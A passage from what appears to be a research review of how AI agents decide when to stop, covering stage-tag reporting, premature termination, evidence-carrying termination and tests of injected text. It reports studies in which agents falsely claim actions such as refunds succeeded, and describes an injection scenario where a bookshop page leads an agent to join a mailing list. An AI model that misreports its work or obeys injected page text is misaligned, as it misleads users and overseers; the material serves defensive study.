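with further terms for combinations of cues. Ye and colleagues' theory predicts a large b_1 and a b_2 near zero. If Zhan and colleagues are right about most models, b_3 should be the largest wherever real reserved tokens can get through, and order effects like those in WhoWins would appear in b_4. It would make sense to start with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which already have results from several of these studies. After each reply, the researchers would ask the model who had sent the line, to separate mistakes about the source from mistakes about rank.

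The remaining step is to intervene directly on how the model represents a command's source. Ye and colleagues showed that user scores predict obedience, but the text around the command also changed between templates. Li and colleagues changed a model's representation of who had written a message without changing its text. The same could be done to the Larkfield page's invitation, shifting its internal representation from tool text towards user text. If the agent then joined the mailing list more often, the mistake about the source would be a cause of the obedience, not just correlated with it.

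## Whether explicit final-answer and stop steps work

An agent with an explicit stop step may stop at the wrong time, submit an answer that its tool results don't support, or let text it has read determine when it stops and what it says. Researchers have plenty of evidence on timing and one controlled study of unsupported answers, but they have hardly tested the influence of outside text.

### Reporting progress during a task

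Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the 17 frameworks, also tested whether models can tell how far along they are in a task. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of businesses such as a phone company. Their only change was to require the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag showing whether it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but hadn't finished, or had completed the task.

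The researchers chose the correct tag for each message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checking its state, regardless of what the agent had said. If the state met the task's goal, the correct tag was "complete". If something had changed but the goal wasn't met, the task was unfinished. Before the first change, the environment looks the same whether an agent needs information or is ready to act, so either of those tags counted as correct.

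Eleven models ran the full set of phone-company tasks, and four of them tagged at most about 10% of their messages. The table shows how often the other seven were right.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting stripped | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting stripped | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
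| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The low mid-task scores overstate the problem for a stop step. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but well-formed tags named a stage the agent had already left, so a harness reading them would correctly keep going. Only the remaining 10% to 18% marked the task as complete.

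GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake. It was always right mid-task but recognised completion less than half the time, apparently because it waited for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. It never reported completion in the 18 messages after it had handed the customer over to a person, or in 42 others where the customer hadn't yet confirmed. It was right in 65 of the remaining 75. The researchers detected confirmations by keyword, so they don't claim that caution caused the errors. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on a slightly smaller set of tasks. It was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% after completion.

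GPT-6 Astra also wrapped every reply in JSON, which the original parser rejected. Under the strict rules, the model scored zero at every stage, so a harness with that parser would have received no usable answers, even though the model was often right.

A second test used 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support, where the researchers could choose exactly when a report was due. For each stage *z*, they measured

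θ_z = P(M·E·V·F = 1 | a report is due and the true stage is *z*),

where M is 1 if the model wrote a message instead of calling a tool, E if it included a report, V if the report named the right stage and F if the format was valid. In six of seven models, θ was 29 to 89 points higher after completion than on average at the earlier stages. Most of the earlier failures were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report, and wrong stages were less common. Telling the model the true stage in the prompt didn't generally close the gap, and neither did switching on reasoning.

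Asking the model directly helped only when it had said nothing. In one set of conversations, a separate question about the current stage got the right answer 98% of the time, although the true stage was the same in every case. When models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers asked again 820 times and always got the same wrong answer. Having a harness ask "Are you sure you have finished?" may therefore reveal very little.

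### Stopping too early

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three faults in how an agent ends a task. Premature termination is stopping before the task is done, a termination miss is carrying on after it is done, and a step loop is repeating earlier steps for no good reason.

Premature termination is hardest to notice when the agent also claims success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 published runs of eight models on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 48% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's last message included a claim that an action, such as a refund, had happened when it had not. Across all the tasks, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead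 of checking whether it had.

The share was only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That may explain the difference, but the evidence is 15 cases from one type of business.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents end with an explicit step that writes "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result, which shows that requiring a status doesn't make it informative. Advani therefore left them out. The other two wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they gave a status. The models were old, the newest being GPT-4o, and current ones may do better.

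Having a second model review the transcript, as in AgentLoop, does not easily solve the problem of false successes. Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench runs. Even with the full task specification, none reached an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements as evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the runs it flagged were not false successes.

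### Finishing without stopping

Robots in simulated houses provide the clearest evidence of termination misses. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, gave 20 models 1,000 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp, and required a final report on the result. They scored the world and the report separately:

W = 1 if the goal holds when the run ends, and B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended with a correct report.

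Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W (40.4% and 39.9%) but very different B (37.1% and 17.4%). InternVL often achieved the goal and then ran out of steps without reporting it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to false reports. When Chen and colleagues told the agents whether their actions had worked, the agents generally completed more tasks, but only some models reported more accurately. The main test was harder than most software tasks because the agents saw only camera images and got no confirmation that an action had succeeded.

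Some programs have no reliable way to stop. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 endless loops in published agent code, and 26 of them were caused partly by letting the model's output control termination. In an example assistant from NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty reply, the program prompted it again for a real answer, with no limit on retries. The study found these faults in code and didn't measure how often they occur in use.

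An explicit approval can also fail because the model never gives it. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a loop in which one agent writes an answer and another criticises it, with Llama 3.1 8B in both roles. The critic could end the loop by approving a draft, but on 60 test questions this saved nothing compared with a fixed limit of six rounds. A rule that ignored the critic worked better. It computed the change in meaning between successive drafts,

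d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}),

where e_t is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of draft *t*, and stopped once d_t had been below 0.06 twice in a row. This took 3.9 rounds on average and saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Stopping after the first draft saved 86% and scored no worse either, so these questions may not have needed a loop.

### How the stopping rule changes the outcome

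Wang and colleagues also measured how many tasks agents completed under different stopping rules. Eight models each attempted 12 two-step tasks six times per rule. Under one rule, the harness read the stage tag, stopped when the tag was "complete" and ended the session if a message had no tag. Under another, it handed the turn to the user whenever the agent wrote a message without a tool call. In two further versions, the harness checked its own records to see whether both steps were done and, if not, prompted the agent to continue.

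| Rule | Tasks completed | Ended by a missing tag | Ended by a false "complete" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Harness's records, plain reminder | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Harness's records, reminder that allows default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent handed the turn to a user who had nothing to add. Missing tags ended far more sessions than false claims of completion did, so ending sessions over a missing tag may have done more harm than the models' misjudgements.

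The no-tool-call rule had a 13-point advantage over the stage tag (95% interval 7 to 19), but only the agents under the tag rule received reporting instructions, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone. The difference also varied by model, from 68 points in favour of the no-tool-call rule to 25 points against it.

The two versions that used the harness's records had the same stopping rule, but completion doubled in the second because its reminder told the agent to use default values for anything it didn't know. The wording of the reminder can matter at least as much as whether the agent or the harness controls when to stop.

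None of these configurations used a tool call to end the run. The nearest evidence comes from a τ²-bench mode that has no customer, where the agent ends the run by calling `done`. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. A task can score zero for reasons other than stopping early, but in one run the agent called `done` after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second when it needed at least 200.

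### Evidence-carrying termination

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to prove its answer from its recorded tool results before the harness lets it finish. This method, called evidence-carrying termination (ECT), has four steps.

1. Before the run, someone other than the agent writes a contract, *R*. It lists the answers the task requires, the calculations allowed for each, and the entities and dates that the evidence must cover.
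2. During the run, an adapter in the harness turns tool results into receipts and stores them in a ledger, *E*. A receipt records which call a value came from, where in the response it was, whether the call succeeded, and which entity and date it concerns.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate, *C*, with a claim for every required answer. Each claim has the form (answer, value, receipts, calculation). The certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the task description and the ledger, so that it can't pass for a certificate from another run.
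4. Ordinary code computes V(C, E, R), which is either "complete" or "continue". If any check fails, the agent continues and receives the reason.

Suppose the user asks how many hours Larkfield Books is open on Saturday, and a tool returns the shop's hours as separate fields. The contract requires one answer, the difference between the closing and opening times. In the ledger, receipt r1 records the Saturday opening time, 10, and r2 records the closing time, 16. The agent claims (Saturday hours, 6, {r1, r2}, difference).

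| Check | Result for this claim |
|---|---|
| Do the fingerprints match the task and the ledger? | Yes |
| Is every required answer present, with no forbidden extras? | Yes, there is only one |
| Does each cited receipt exist and come from a successful call? | Yes, r1 and r2 |
| Do the receipts cover the right shop and day? | Yes, Larkfield Books on Saturday |
| Does the contract allow this calculation? | Yes, a difference |
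| Does repeating it give the claimed value? | Yes, 16 − 10 = 6 |

The code returns "complete". If the agent had claimed 7 hours, the last check would have failed. If it had cited Friday's closing time, the check on shop and day would have failed. But if the shop now closes at 2 and its page is out of date, every check still passes and the user is told 6 hours instead of 4.

ECT could do more about mistaken authorship if the contract also required the closing time from the map listing. An agent that mistook the shop's sentence about the notice on the door for its own work would then be unable to finish, because the ledger would have no receipt from the listing.

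In the main trial, each run started with either all the evidence collected or some of it missing. Liu compared ECT with an existing critic program that decides when to stop, the same critic inside a controller that can try once to recover, and a language model that reads the full record. The comparison covered 22 tasks and excluded two others that tested ECT's trust assumptions.

| Method | Unsupported stops, of 66 runs with missing evidence | Supported completions, of all 132 runs | Failed to accept complete evidence, of 66 runs |
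|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The zero is nearly guaranteed by design, because ECT refuses any answer that fails its checks and most of the test's faults matched one of those checks. An earlier test on fixed snapshots had the same bias. In that test, ECT accepted none of 288 faulty states, while the critic accepted 252. On three types of fault that Liu added later, ECT made no unsupported stops in 18 runs and the controller made 6.

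ECT's 97 supported completions are more informative than its lack of unsupported stops, since a checker that refused every answer would also have no unsupported stops. ECT completed only five more tasks than the controller, with a 95% interval of 0 to 9 percentage points, but the checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks here. The controller's other 40 runs ended in unsupported answers, while ECT's other 35 ended without an accepted answer. An operator can see which runs have no accepted answer and send them to a person, but can't tell an unsupported answer from a supported one by looking at it.

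On average, ECT took 0.9 more decision turns per run than the controller, nearly doubling the number of turns. It also used about 4,650 more tokens and took 2.3 seconds longer. The extra cost was about a quarter of a cent per run, which is small for a task that matters.

The tasks were synthetic, with tools that returned tidy data, and the trial used a single model setup. Liu also assumes that the contract specifies the right requirements and that the adapter records results accurately. A faulty adapter could produce a consistent ledger of false values. Web pages would be much harder for the adapter to handle because it would have to extract the opening hours from ordinary prose. If it used a language model to do that, the model would be reading untrusted text inside the part of the system that ECT trusts.

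### Injected text and the decision to stop

A limited search found no controlled test of a final-answer or stop step as a defence against injected text, and no comparison of such steps with plain function calling under attack. The closest result is in *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that injected text made agents based on eight models take 2.33 times as many steps on average. The effect was smaller on tasks where the agent could check objectively that it had finished. Outside text can therefore influence when an agent stops, but the study doesn't show whether any particular stop step would prevent this.

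Harmless information can also affect when an agent reports that it is finished. In one scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed the tool that the agent needed for the last step and added a field saying that another system would handle that step. The task remained unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. When a follow-up varied the two changes separately, the field alone increased false reports. The reports may have meant only that the agent's own part was done, but a harness that treated them as a stop signal would still have ended the task early.

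A stop step alone probably won't help much. An agent that obeys the Larkfield page and joins the mailing list does so before it submits an answer, so the stop step comes too late to prevent it. The step also adds little protection against the harness mistaking the shop's text for the agent's answer, because plain function calling normally prevents that already. ECT would reject an answer without a matching receipt, but someone who controls the page also controls the value in the receipt.

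To test this, researchers could run the bookshop agent under four stopping rules: a turn without a tool call, a terminal tool that takes free text, one that takes only two times of day, and one that also checks evidence. The model, tools and all other instructions would stay the same, which was not the case in the comparison of stage tags with the no-tool-call rule. Each rule would face a clean version of the shop's page and three altered ones, with an invitation to join the mailing list, the claim about the notice on the door, or a statement that more work remains. If F is the share of runs that go wrong, the protection that a rule *s* adds to plain function calling is

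[F(plain, altered) − F(plain, clean)] − [F(s, altered) − F(s, clean)].

For example, suppose an altered page raised failures from 10% to 40% with plain function calling and from 12% to 30% with a terminal tool. The increases are 30 and 18 percentage points, so the tool would have prevented 12 points of harm. Without subtracting the failures on the clean page, a rule that only made the agent better or worse at its job could look like a defence or a weakness.

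The researchers would count unwanted actions, early stops, extra steps and wrong answers separately, and let attackers put equal effort into adapting to each rule. If the stop step comes too late to prevent unwanted actions, the agent should join the mailing list equally often under all four rules. The claim about the notice should lose its effect only under the evidence check, and only if the contract requires the second source.
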